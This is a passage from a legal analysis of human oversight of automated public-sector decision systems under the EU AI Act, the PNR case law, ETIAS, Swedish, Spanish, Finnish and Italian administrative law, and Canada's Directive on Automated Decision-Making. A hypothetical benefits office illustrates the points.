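The Act is vague about when oversight should happen. Overseers must be able to act while the system is in use, which leaves out the months when technical staff choose the training data and the threshold. The Act also doesn't specify whether a person must see an output before it takes effect, so an officer who reviews each refusal beforehand and an analyst who studies last month's refusals could both be carrying out oversight under Article 14. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the lack of provisions on how long oversight should last.

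The final EU AI Act is clearer than the proposal about who should carry out human oversight. The proposal required users to follow the provider's instructions but did not require them to appoint competent people. Article 26 added this requirement, but it doesn't specify whether those people should be competent in the law, the software or both.

Enqvist's criticism about providers still has merit. Suppose a supplier's manual gives a workload of 60 flagged claims per officer in an eight-hour day. That allows eight minutes a claim, when the office's officers now have 20. The supplier has never seen the office's files, and a product that needs few reviewers is easier to sell. An office that followed the manual would comply with Article 26 on instructions but give its officers too little time to review claims effectively.

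It makes sense to put much of the duty on providers because they can build a control once for every customer, and most authorities couldn't build it at all. But the office should test the provider's assumptions on the office's own claims before signing a contract. AESIA similarly tells deployers to run acceptance tests to check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

### Can one person have all five abilities?

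Under the Act, a deployer can divide oversight among several people. Article 14 refers to the "natural persons" who carry it out, and the Act doesn't require one person to do all of it.

*Judges-in-the-loop?* considers judges who oversee a high-risk decision support system by reviewing each output and deciding whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. After examining judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, it concludes that the task is too big for them alone and proposes another way of involving them.

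Judges have more legal training, independence and authority than almost any other official. If they can't do all the work of oversight, a case officer with 5,000 flagged claims a year probably can't either. The comparison is limited because a court must protect judicial independence when it supervises how judges use software, whereas a benefits office can instruct its staff.

AESIA recommends a multidisciplinary structure that includes the service's managers, technical staff, lawyers and auditors. It says overseers need abilities (a) and (c) to understand the system, and (b), (d) and (e) to remain independent of it.

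One of its examples, similar to the benefits office, is a system that proposes how much aid a poor family should get, with an official checking every proposal. The guide suggests that the system show officials in plain language whether it is following the aid policy, how accurate its predictions have been and whether it treats similar families alike. Technicians would get the same information in technical form. This is useful because an administrator who can see those figures has much of ability (a) without reading any code, though she still depends on technical staff to calculate them correctly.

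To test for automation bias, AESIA's guide suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to propose some wrong amounts and the office records whether officials notice. The guide allows this only in a test environment, because a planted error in the live system could lead to a real one. But officials who know they are in a test may check more carefully than usual, so the planted test claims described earlier would give a more realistic result.

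AESIA's advice on when people should step in is harder to apply. For high-risk systems, it generally recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many, because later correction may not undo the harm. But AESIA also says in the same guide that involving people in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. The fraud model scores all 100,000 claims, so validating every output would mean reading the 95,000 low scores too. It would be more sensible for an officer to confirm each payment stop before it takes effect and check a sample of the other claims.

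When an office divides the abilities needed for oversight among several people, one of those abilities may be missing. Corrêa and colleagues list the lack of provisions on organisational oversight among the Act's weaknesses. Article 26 requires the office to appoint suitable people but doesn't require anyone to check that together they have all five abilities listed in Article 14(4). The responsible manager could check this in an hour by comparing the list with a staff chart, and should repeat the check whenever someone leaves.

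### The technical standard and Commission guidance

A draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, would give providers more detail on how to meet Article 14. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. AESIA described the draft as still in development in December 2025, and late standards were among the reasons for the postponement in July 2026. The International Organization for Standardization has also been working on human oversight guidelines, ISO/IEC 42105, which would apply to any kind of organisation.

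A standard of this kind would help the office more as a provider than as a deployer. It can specify what a stop button must do, but a legal presumption that the product complies doesn't show that the office's case officers have enough time to use the button.

The Commission's guidelines may fill some of that gap. The Act already required guidelines on Article 14, and the amendments extended them to deployers' duties under Article 26. The amendments also require the Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. The European Parliament and Council set no deadline for the oversight guidelines, which need only be ready "in due time", although they set one of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law. National guides such as AESIA's are useful in the meantime but aren't binding.

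### Passenger data: people choose the criteria and check the matches

EU border law is more specific than the AI Act about who examines what. Under a 2016 directive on passenger name records, airlines send booking data to a police unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with databases and with criteria that are supposed to indicate terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in June 2022 (*Ligue des droits humains*, C-817/19).

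The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. An official must individually review every match by non-automated means before the unit passes it on, and no authority may make a decision that harms a passenger based on automated processing alone. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities must take the reviewer's result into account and, where appropriate, prefer it.

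The individual review mattered so much because, according to Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the software picked out were false matches. The court accepted that the system could still be suitable for its purpose if the review worked properly. But the figure counts only the mistakes that reviewers caught, not those they missed, and experiments on reviewers give little reason to assume that they missed none.

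The court also gave reviewers more guidance than Article 14 does. Member states must set clear and precise rules for the review, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime. The units must document their work so that others can check it. Two officials reviewing the same match should then reach the same result for the same reasons, which is difficult if they are told only to use their judgment.

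The court held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, even if people review the resulting matches. It added that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can tell why the program produced a match, which would deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court.

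It is debatable whether this excludes every machine-learned model. The ban on self-learning, like the French Constitutional Council's 2018 test, may allow a model with fixed weights. But the objection about opacity applies equally to a deep neural network with fixed weights. A readable model with fixed weights that an official has approved would have the best chance of satisfying both parts of the reasoning.

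The judgment therefore requires people to examine the system as well as its outputs. They must set specific, non-discriminatory criteria and review them regularly in light of experience. The unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority must be able to check that the processing is lawful and doesn't discriminate. A court hearing a passenger's case must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. Nobody has to review passengers the software didn't match, so the procedure is better at protecting innocent people than at measuring how many dangerous ones the software misses.

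### ETIAS: four bodies and one application

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which will screen visa-exempt travellers before they visit 30 European countries, is not yet operating. The EU's *ETIAS Info Pack* (February 2026) still gave the start as the last quarter of 2026. By August the launch had been postponed indefinitely, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). Rowland (2026) reported in *ETIAS* on 17 October that there was no launch date and that a start in 2026 was unlikely. The Commission has said only that it will set a date once all the conditions are in place, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

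The 2018 regulation that created ETIAS divides the work as follows:

| Body | Main task | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| eu-LISA, the EU's agency for large IT systems | Builds and maintains the software | The system |
| ETIAS Central Unit, at the border agency Frontex | Sets and evaluates the risk indicators, and checks whether a match concerns the right person | The system's criteria and single matches |
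| National units | Decide applications that produced a match | Single cases |
| Fundamental Rights Guidance Board | Appraises the effects on privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, and makes recommendations | The criteria and their effects overall |

Suppose a Canadian nurse applies. The software compares her details with EU databases, such as the one for wanted people and entry bans, and with the risk indicators. The indicators combine facts such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation and no official sees the application.

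If there is a match, the Central Unit first checks whether the record belongs to her, to catch mix-ups like Fault B. If the match is correct or doubt remains, the application goes to a national unit. The national unit may not automatically refuse her for fitting a risk indicator and must assess the risk individually.

This arrangement has an advantage over the benefits office's because the officials who decide cases did not write the indicators and so have no stake in defending them. The board also includes representatives of the EDPS and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. But the Central Unit evaluates indicators that it set itself. The board can recommend changes but can't suspend an indicator, even if it thinks the indicator discriminates and the Central Unit disagrees.

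A bad indicator could also be hard to notice from any one country. Suppose one wrongly flags 900 nurses a year, spread evenly over 30 countries. Each national unit would see 30 of them among its other cases and might clear every one without suspecting a pattern. The Central Unit could find the problem by comparing the outcomes of all the indicator's matches, so it needs to do this routinely and share the results with the board.

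A refused traveller can appeal, but only in the country that refused her and under its national law. The court there can review the national unit's decision, but the indicator that led to it came from an EU agency in Warsaw. Even if she wins, the indicator stays in use unless someone tells the Central Unit.

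## National administrative law in Sweden, Spain, Finland and Italy

The EU AI Act probably doesn't cover software that calculates benefit entitlements, so responsibility for its decisions depends on national administrative law. Responsibility can mean defending a decision on appeal, fixing the system or being punished for a mistake, and these may fall to different people. Swedish law permits automated decisions without naming anyone to oversee them. In Spain, each authority must designate a body for every task. Finnish law requires responsibility to be assigned to named people and makes staff criminally liable for how they do the work. Italian law treats AI as support for an official, who remains responsible.

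### Sweden permits automation and names no overseer

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act (Svensk författningssamling, *Förvaltningslag*, 2017) took effect in July 2018. Section 28 allows an authority's decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. The Act doesn't restrict automation to simple cases or require anyone to check the software beforehand.

An automated decision must still meet the Act's ordinary requirements. Before deciding, the authority must normally show the person all the material that matters to the decision and let them comment. If the decision affects someone noticeably, it must state which rules the authority applied and which facts determined the outcome. The person can appeal to an administrative court within three weeks.

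Section 31's ordinary documentation requirement fits automation badly. It requires a document showing who made each written decision, but doesn't specify what to record when no person did. Although the section doesn't require it, an authority could sensibly record the software version and the manager who approved it, which would give a court somewhere to start.

The Act also requires an authority to change a decision that is obviously wrong in an important respect if it can do so quickly, simply and without harming any individual party. The authority can generally withdraw a favourable decision only if the decision or the rules behind it allowed for this, urgent safety reasons require it, or the person gave false or misleading information. A Swedish benefits office would therefore probably have to correct the refusals and underpayments caused by Fault A, the misstated earnings rule. It couldn't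 easily reclaim money from people it had overpaid unless benefits legislation set a different rule.

As enacted, section 28 didn't apply to municipal decisions open to a special legality review under the Local Government Act, and neither did the duties to hear the person and give reasons. This is partly why it mattered that Gothenburg described its school placement software as mere support for human decisions.

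Some municipalities have since written their own rules. According to Sundsvalls kommun's *Automatiserade beslut för elevresor* (2022), operational, legal and technical staff together prepared guidelines that every department must follow. The guidelines allow automation only where the rules are clear and the law permits it. For school travel, for example, a software robot checks the distance between a child's home and school. Gothenburg's experience shows why all three kinds of staff are needed. Developers can calculate distance in several ways, lawyers have to determine which one the law means, and school staff know where the river lies between a home and a school.

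The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) found that automated decisions were common and usually improved efficiency and legal certainty, but that control and follow-up were inadequate. The full report, Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), made recommendations to the government and four agencies, including the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency. The Act does not make anyone in particular responsible for control and follow-up. A statutory duty might not have been enough to get this work done, but the auditors would have had someone to ask about it.

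Regeringen's *Digitalisering och AI för korrekta utbetalningar*, a government delegation's report on five agencies that make payments, warns that although automation can make an agency's checks more uniform and accurate, the agency may also drop important checks when it automates. The Swedish Act does not require any particular person to approve that choice.

### Spain designates a body for every task

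Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 covers any act an authority carries out entirely by electronic means in an administrative procedure, without a public employee's direct involvement. The authority must first designate the bodies competent for the specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, for auditing the system and its source code. It must also name the body responsible for the decision if someone appeals.

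The article doesn't say whether the designated bodies should be technical or administrative. Published designation orders show how authorities have chosen. Tesorería General de la Seguridad Social's *Resolución de 17 de junio de 2024* (2024) automates the social security treasury's decisions on who may use its electronic system for submitting data. Autoridad Portuaria de Barcelona's *Resolución de 24 de julio de 2023* (2023) sets out a standard division of tasks for the port's automated procedures.

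| Task | Social security treasury | Port of Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | The subdirectorate for registration, contributions and collection | The department that handles the procedure |
| Programming and maintenance | The social security IT directorate | Normally the information systems directorate |
| Supervision | The IT directorate | Normally the information systems directorate |
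| Quality control and audit | The IT directorate | Internal audit, information systems or both |
| Responsibility on appeal | The provincial directors | The body competent to make the decision |

In both cases, administrators write the specifications and technical staff do most of the remaining work. The treasury's IT directorate audits source code that it wrote itself. It may find programming errors, but it has little reason to question whether the specifications match the law, and the administrators who wrote the specifications have no task after launch.

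The order treats each decision as if the provincial director had made it, so the directors are responsible for the results of software they neither specify nor supervise. An applicant can appeal to the treasury's Directorate-General within a month and may get a wrong decision reversed. But the order does not require anyone to tell the IT directorate why the appeal succeeded, so the software could repeat the mistake.

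The port's instruction has better safeguards. The department that writes the specifications and the one that programs the system must both sign a feasibility study before the port approves automation. The system must be audited at least every two years, although the staff who maintain it can still do the audit. If the software makes a real decision, it must apply objective, published criteria that let applicants predict the result before they apply, which rules out a secret fraud score.

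### Cerrillo and Velasco's proposal for Spain

In *Propuesta normativa sobre la actuación administrativa automatizada*, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico (2025), two Spanish professors of administrative law, criticise Article 41 for not specifying which decisions authorities may automate or how authorities should choose them. They also object that it doesn't define "electronic means", and so doesn't prevent authorities from using AI, and that it sets no limit on automating discretionary decisions.

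Some Spanish regions have set their own limits. Catalonia allows automation only for acts that a program can perform using objective criteria, and Andalusia excludes value judgements. A Galician bill would have allowed software to exercise discretion in exceptional cases, if the authority had already fully exercised its own discretion when it designed the system. This realistically describes what a manager does when she approves a fraud threshold, but it also means that nobody considers the individual claimant afterwards.

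Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico propose a new Article 41 that would expressly cover both rule-based systems and AI. Before launching a system, an authority would have to give a reasoned assessment of how far it is automating, what legal effects it expects and how the system would affect people's rights. It would also publish a description of the system's design and operation, and of the arrangements for supervision, control and accountability. The authority could set up a panel to hear complaints about automated decisions, as an alternative to an ordinary administrative appeal.

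The assessment would be a clear improvement, because the authority would have to justify automation before dividing up the work. However, the proposed text drops the list of tasks for which an authority must designate a body, so an authority could comply by describing a supervision "mechanism" without saying who supervises. Adding the assessment and keeping the list would be better, especially since, as the Supreme Court observed in the BOSCO case, Spain has no independent authority to ensure that such programs work correctly.

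Another paragraph would allow automated decisions with legal effects as long as the authority guarantees people's rights under data protection law. This is somewhat circular, because Article 22 of the GDPR relies on the authorising law to provide suitable safeguards, and the proposal refers back to data protection law for them.

The professors also quote local rules from Madrid and Barcelona but consider them of little interest because they mostly repeat Article 41. That seems unfair to Madrid. Its 2021 guidelines assign supervision and control of how an automated procedure works to managers competent in its subject matter, whereas the treasury assigned supervision to its IT directorate. Madrid's rule at least keeps someone who knows the law involved after launch, though those managers will need technical staff to show them what the software is doing.

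### Finland: rules written by people, checked by people with names

Finland's Parliamentary Ombudsman investigated errors in automated taxation that affected thousands of taxpayers before parliament passed general rules on automation. The rules took effect on 1 May 2023 in two acts published in Finlands författningssamling. Act 487/2023, *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), sets out when software may decide a case. Act 488/2023, *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023), sets out what the authority's staff must do.

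Software may decide a case alone only if nothing in the case requires case-by-case judgement, or if an official or another person handling the case has already made that judgement. For example, if it were unclear whether a claimant and her lodger form one household, a case officer would have to settle that question before the software could calculate the allowance and issue the decision.

The software must also apply rules that a natural person drew up in advance. A machine-learned model therefore cannot decide a claim, even if the model is as simple and readable as a logistic regression, because its weights come from data. A convoluted set of thousands of hand-written rules meets this requirement, although it may be harder to understand. But the authority must also document its rules clearly and fully enough to show that they are lawful, which should discourage the most convoluted rule sets.

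Act 488/2023 divides the work as follows:

- The authority documents who is responsible for each task, and records the rules. The documents must explain how the procedure avoids discrimination, how it establishes the facts and hears the person, and how it gives reasons.
- An approver checks that the documents are lawful. The authority records the approver's identity and the date.
- A named person is responsible for quality assurance. Before launch and whenever the procedure changes, the authority must make sure that it works as the documents describe.
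- A named person is responsible for quality control and errors once the system is in use. The authority must monitor whether decisions are correct, fix any fault that could affect them without delay, and record the fault, its consequences and the repair.

Approval and quality assurance are separate checks that an authority can easily confuse. The approver compares the written rules with the statute, while quality assurance compares the software with the written rules. Robodebt's income averaging would have passed quality assurance, but an honest approver should have rejected it. In Colorado, programmers misread policy when they wrote it into code, so quality assurance would have been more likely to catch the errors.

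The Act doesn't specify whether these people should be administrators or technical staff. An approver has to know the law, while a tester or developer could do much of the quality assurance. The Act also doesn't require a different person for each task, so a small authority could give them all to one official, who would then be checking her own work.

Before launch, the authority responsible for the procedure must also make a formal deployment decision. This decision states why the conditions for automation are met, which documents support this, when use will begin and who made the decision. The authority publishes it online, and every automated decision must state that software made it and where to find the deployment decision. A claimant who is refused can thus trace the refusal to an official who chose to automate. Charlotta Kronblad would have had far less to prove in Gothenburg if the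 city had been required to publish such a document.

PRH, Finland's patent and registration office, publishes its decisions to deploy automated procedures, along with descriptions of those procedures. It assesses in advance which factors allow or prevent automation, and an officer handles any application or notification that doesn't meet the conditions for it. PRH doesn't treat a decision as automated if the software only drafts it and an officer checks and finalises it.

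The statute covers only decisions that no person reviews and approves. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, it therefore creates an incentive for token review, because an authority that has an official approve every draft avoids the requirements for a deployment decision, named roles and notice to the claimant.

With few exceptions, an authority may automate a decision about an individual only if that individual can ask a person to reconsider every part of it free of charge. Software can't decide a request for reconsideration. These reviews may take less staff time than expected. If the benefits office refused 12,000 claims a year and one claimant in ten asked for reconsideration, 1,200 reviews of half an hour each would take 600 hours, or about a third of one official's working year. But these reviews, like appeals, would reveal few overpayments.

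### Will criminal liability make staff hide mistakes?

Finland's constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions. Anyone whose rights a civil servant violates can demand the civil servant's punishment as well as compensation. Section 28 g of Act 488/2023 extends criminal official liability to public employees who aren't civil servants when they carry out tasks under the Act, but excludes removal from office as a penalty. A developer working for the benefits office on an ordinary contract of employment could therefore be prosecuted over her part in quality assurance.

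The argument for this is that officials should remain responsible for the public power they exercise through software. If a case officer can be liable for a refusal that harms one claimant, it would be odd to exempt a colleague whose rule leads to 2,000 refusals. Clear duties also protect staff, because a tester whose task is set out in writing can show that approving the rule was somebody else's job.

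Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents in aviation and other fields, objects that prosecuting people for errors doesn't prevent the next one. He argues that prosecution blames one person for a failure with many causes and teaches everyone else to keep quiet. Frontline staff at British train companies, for example, told researchers that they were reluctant to report mishaps directly to their superiors and needed a confidential way to do it.

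The objection is especially strong for the Finnish Act, because the person responsible for errors must ensure that the authority documents each error and its consequences. If she approved a faulty test herself, that documentation may be evidence against her, and she could be tempted to describe the fault as a routine update.

A 2014 EU aviation regulation protects airline staff who report safety problems, but not those who act wilfully or show serious disregard for an obvious risk. Finland could adopt a similar compromise and reserve punishment for people who conceal a fault or ignore a clear warning, such as a lawyer's advice that a rule is unlawful. Honest mistakes that people report promptly would lead to repair and compensation instead. This would keep personal responsibility for the worst conduct and make the error records more reliable.

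The threat of liability may be mostly symbolic in practice. A wrong payment can result from a lawyer's interpretation, a developer's code and another agency's data, and a prosecutor would struggle to show which person caused it. The Act's duties extend to private bodies that perform public administrative tasks, but section 28 g refers to public employees, so it probably doesn't cover a contractor's programmer who only supplies the software. Colorado's experience with contractors suggests that this gap could be important.

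The other three statutes cover staff in less detail. The Swedish Act contains no liability rule for people who build or run automated systems, and Article 41 of the Spanish law identifies only the body responsible on appeal. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* compares several legal systems and concludes that the head of the authority or a delegated official is accountable as if they had made the decision. A fault in the algorithm then counts as an administrative error, which can lead to annulment or compensation. This helps the claimant, but the developer and the manager who caused the fault may never learn of it.

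### Italy keeps the official responsible

Italy's Law 132/2025, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), has applied since October 2025. Under Article 14, public authorities may use AI only to support their decision-making. They must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, who remains "solely responsible" for any decision or procedure involving AI. They must also make sure that those affected can find out how the AI works and trace its use.

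Ferrari Zumbini takes this to mean that an official should examine every AI output before the decision becomes final and be free to override it. On that reading, Italy relies entirely on a kind of review in which officials have often missed errors. The law makes the case officer responsible for the outcome even if a manager lowers the fraud threshold and leaves the officer too little time for each claim.

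The word "solely" may only mean that the official can't blame the machine. It would not then excuse the manager who set the threshold or the data scientist who trained the model. This is the fairer interpretation, because those people control most of what the case officer sees. The law would be clearer if it gave them duties of their own.

Article 14 also requires authorities to take technical, organisational and training measures, but they must do so with the staff and money they already have. An office that can't hire enough officials to read every output will either limit its use of AI, which may be what the legislature wanted, or let its staff approve outputs without reading them.

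Italy's AI law adopts the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so it probably doesn't cover simple rule-based software. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico note that Italy's 1990 law on administrative procedure has no rule on automated procedures either. Oversight of rule-based systems therefore depends mainly on principles from the courts, including the Council of State's requirement that people can learn how an algorithm works. A fully automated refusal can be lawful if the software follows fixed rules, while an AI system may only assist a human decision-maker.

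Under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. This may conflict with the law's Article 14, which appears to cover every administrative use of AI, including uses such as tax assessment that fall outside the AI Act's oversight duties. A tax authority might cite Article 3(5) to argue that it has no extra obligations. A claimant could reply that Article 14 regulates how officials exercise their powers, not the AI system itself. The claimant's argument seems stronger, because Article 14 would otherwise add almost nothing.

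Italy is preparing more detailed rules. In March 2026 its digital agency, AgID (2026), consulted on draft guidelines for developing AI in public administration. Governo italiano's *Relazione illustrativa* explains a draft decree under the 2025 law that covers public administration, health, work and justice. Either the guidelines or the decree would be a suitable place to specify who checks a model before an official has to rely on it.

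### The four laws side by side

| | What people must examine | Who examines it | When | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | No specific duty to examine the system; single decisions on appeal or correction | No named overseer | After the decision | The authority; no special rule for staff |
| Spain | The system's operation and quality and, where appropriate, its source code | Bodies that the authority designates, often technical ones | Designation before launch, supervision during use | The body designated for appeals |
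| Finland | The written rules, the software's match with them, and the correctness of decisions | An approver, people named for quality assurance and control, and a person for reconsiderations | Before launch, after changes and during use | The authority, with criminal liability for staff |
| Italy (AI only) | The AI's output in each case | The official who decides | Before the decision | The official, who is "solely responsible" |

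Ferrari Zumbini distinguishes three stages of human supervision, which are before a system's launch, during its operation, and between its output and the authority's decision. She regards human supervision as a minimum that the legal systems she studied share, though they differ widely in how they provide it. Sweden's Act is hard to reconcile with that minimum because it doesn't require supervision at any of these stages. Finland provides for supervision at the first two stages, and for reconsideration by a person only on request.

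### How the benefits office would fare in each country

The Finnish rules are most useful for Fault A. The approver has to compare the earnings rule with the statute, and if the office discovers the fault later, a named person has to make sure it is repaired. The office must be able to show for at least five years which rules it applied to each case, so it can identify the decisions that used the wrong one. It can calculate what it owes only if it has also kept the claimants' earnings. In Spain, a technical auditor could catch a programmer's departure from the specifications, but not an error that the administrators wrote into them. Under Swedish law, the fault would be discovered only by chance or through an appeal by someone who works out that three months' earnings should have counted. Italy's 2025 law wouldn't apply.

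In Fault B, the system attaches another woman's earnings to a claim. Sweden protects the claimant better than its lack of overseers suggests, because the office must normally show her the earnings record before refusing her claim, and she would see at once that the wages weren't hers. The office may skip this step if it is obviously unnecessary, but assuming so would be unwise when the data comes from another authority. Finland requires technical measures to keep data accurate and up to date, and a person must look at the claim again if the claimant asks. In Spain she can appeal, but Article 41 itself has no rule on data accuracy.

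The fraud model's higher rate of false flags for people born abroad (Fault C) shows a gap in the Finnish system. The duty to document how automated decisions avoid discrimination may not apply to the model, because a flag doesn't end a case and a case officer decides every flagged claim. It is less clear whether the office could use a learned model to choose which claims the software grants without review. The model doesn't calculate the allowance, but its score determines whether a person looks at the claim, and no person wrote the rule behind that score. Spain's law is broader because it covers single steps in a procedure as well as final decisions. An automatic payment stop would probably count as a step, so the office would have to appoint a body to supervise it. Italy's law covers the model but makes case officers responsible, and they see one flagged claim at a time, so they can't detect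 the pattern of false flags.

None of the four laws would give the woman with the dying brother her allowance (Fault D), because the statute itself counts his pension. But if parliament added a hardship clause, Finland's law would prevent the software from refusing her until a person had considered whether the refusal was unreasonably harsh, because that decision requires case-by-case judgement. The office would need to recognise such claims, for instance by asking on the form whether anyone in the household is seriously ill and sending those claims to a case officer.

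## Oversight duties in Canada and the United States

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, makes one senior administrator responsible for each automated decision system in the federal government and requires more overseers as the potential harm increases. The responsible official is usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system. That official must publish an impact assessment, consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage, have the data and model tested for bias before launch, and have the system's results monitored afterwards.

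The department must make sure somebody can examine the software, though the assistant deputy minister doesn't have to read code. If the department buys a proprietary system, the government has to keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it, so the department deals with access while negotiating the contract.

The directive applies even when an official makes the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, it covers any score, summary or recommendation that an officer sees while deciding a case. At the benefits office, it would cover the fraud model even though case officers decide every flagged claim. It probably wouldn't cover the entitlement software, because the directive excludes calculations and straightforward statutory criteria, so Fault A, the misstated earnings rule, could go unexamined. The Canada Revenue Agency is also exempt because of the law that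 created it, so tax is as large a gap in Canada as under the EU AI Act.

### How a questionnaire sets the level of oversight

Each system gets an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The department determines the level with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total. A system that scores up to 25% of those points is at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and above 75% at Level IV.

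The level determines who has to be involved. Under the 2023 text of the directive, the main differences were:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts who review the system before launch | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who may make the final decision | The software | The software | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on design and function | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
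| Who approves the launch | No special approval | No special approval | The head of the department | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

In the scoring, questions about data can add 55 points, while those about the decision and its impact on people can add only 60 combined. A system with the worst possible answers about its decision and impact, and no other points, would score 36% and land at Level II, where software may decide alone. Few real systems would score nothing elsewhere, but the weights still seem to produce too low a score for a system that uses little data and does a lot of harm.

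A department can also lower its risk score by 15% if its answers earn at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers this to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II, so a person no longer has to make the final decision. Some of the mitigation points come from safeguards such as consultation and audit trails, which are useful but don't replace that person.

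Another instruction requires a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It is harder to defend for risk questions, because a department that has never looked into a risk gets the same score as one that has ruled it out.

The Treasury Board amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. The proposals in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every human override, and use these records to correct the system. Staff at all levels would get training suited to their role. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the software, while at Levels III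 and IV a person would still make the final decision. The proposals would also drop the duty to release government-owned source code.

The record of overrides would be especially useful because an analyst could use it to find a mistake that several officers had each corrected only once.

The official summary of the adopted changes, in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, is more general, listing more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The questionnaire's instructions, updated in May 2026, now require departments to approve their assessments as well as review and update them. The type of outside review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

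### An employment insurance model at Level I

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how a department answered the questionnaire for a machine-learning model. When new information arrives about an employment insurance claim, officers recalculate the benefit. They had about 300,000 recalculations a year from 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the cases with no predicted change and send the rest to officers.

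The system scored 30 points, which placed it at Level I. Under the rules at the time, it needed no outside review, staff training or notice to claimants.

Several of the department's answers warranted review by someone else. The department described its clients, who had lost their jobs, as not particularly vulnerable. It rated the economic impact as little or none and reported that the model identified unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time. If that means one in ten of the claims it would close should have changed, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. The department had not done a gender-based analysis of the data, and the system could not produce reasons for its predictions.

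It also described the system as partial automation, in which software supports an officer. That description fits the claims that officers still recalculate. It fits less well when the programme closes a claim because the model predicts no change, since the prediction then almost amounts to the decision.

The department planned one very good check, in which staff would review by hand a random selection of the claims for which the model predicted no change, since officers would not otherwise see them. An outside expert might have asked how many claims staff would review and what error rate would make the department stop using the model. But the directive did not require an outside expert, because the department's own answers had put the system at Level I.

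### What the reviewers of a work permit system examined

Systems at Level II or above need a peer review before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends technical and ethical expertise and expects reviewers to have at least five years' work experience, though a department may accept a combination of education and experience instead. Reviewers first check whether the department answered the questionnaire correctly, because wrong answers could put the system at the wrong level, with the wrong safeguards. They may also look at the source code, data, test results and staffing plans, but they don't have to reproduce the system's outputs.

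The reviewers have no veto. Their report goes to the assistant deputy minister, with a response in which the department accepts each recommendation or explains why it doesn't. The official who wants the system therefore also considers the criticism of it. Publication makes it more awkward to ignore a serious warning, and at the two highest levels someone more senior has to approve the launch.

The Government of Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* covers a rule-based system at the immigration department that sorts applications and automatically finds some routine applicants eligible. An officer still checks whether each applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision.

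Data scientists from Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, carried out the review. They read the impact assessment, an analysis of effects on different groups, the plan for quality checks, and documents on the system's purpose, requirements and rules. All of these came from the immigration department, so the reviewers examined the system as its owners described it. Reviewers who work only from documents can find an unlawful rule in the specification, but they would miss a rule that a programmer had coded differently, as happened in Colorado's benefits system.

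The reviewers found the system accurate and easy to interpret and had no significant concerns about launching it. They recommended that the department state clearly which team would audit the system after launch and how it would train officers not to rely on it too much. The reviewers thought officers might check an applicant's admissibility less strictly once they knew the system had approved the applicant's eligibility.

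The department responded that staff would fully assess a random sample of applications by hand twice a week. This is sensible, particularly if those staff can't see what the system concluded. The department also left the system's rules out of the officers' manual to reduce automation bias, which is more doubtful. Officers still see that the system has approved an applicant, and that approval might influence them. Without the rules, they are also less able to notice when one is wrong.

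The system can approve eligibility but can't refuse anyone. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, similarly states that the department's AI tools can neither make nor recommend refusals. This limit protects applicants from the most direct harm, an automated refusal. But officers might still refuse more of the people whom the system did not approve, a risk the department acknowledged in its response to the reviewers. The department could test for this by comparing refusal rates for similar applications before and after the system's launch.

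### Evidence on compliance in Canada

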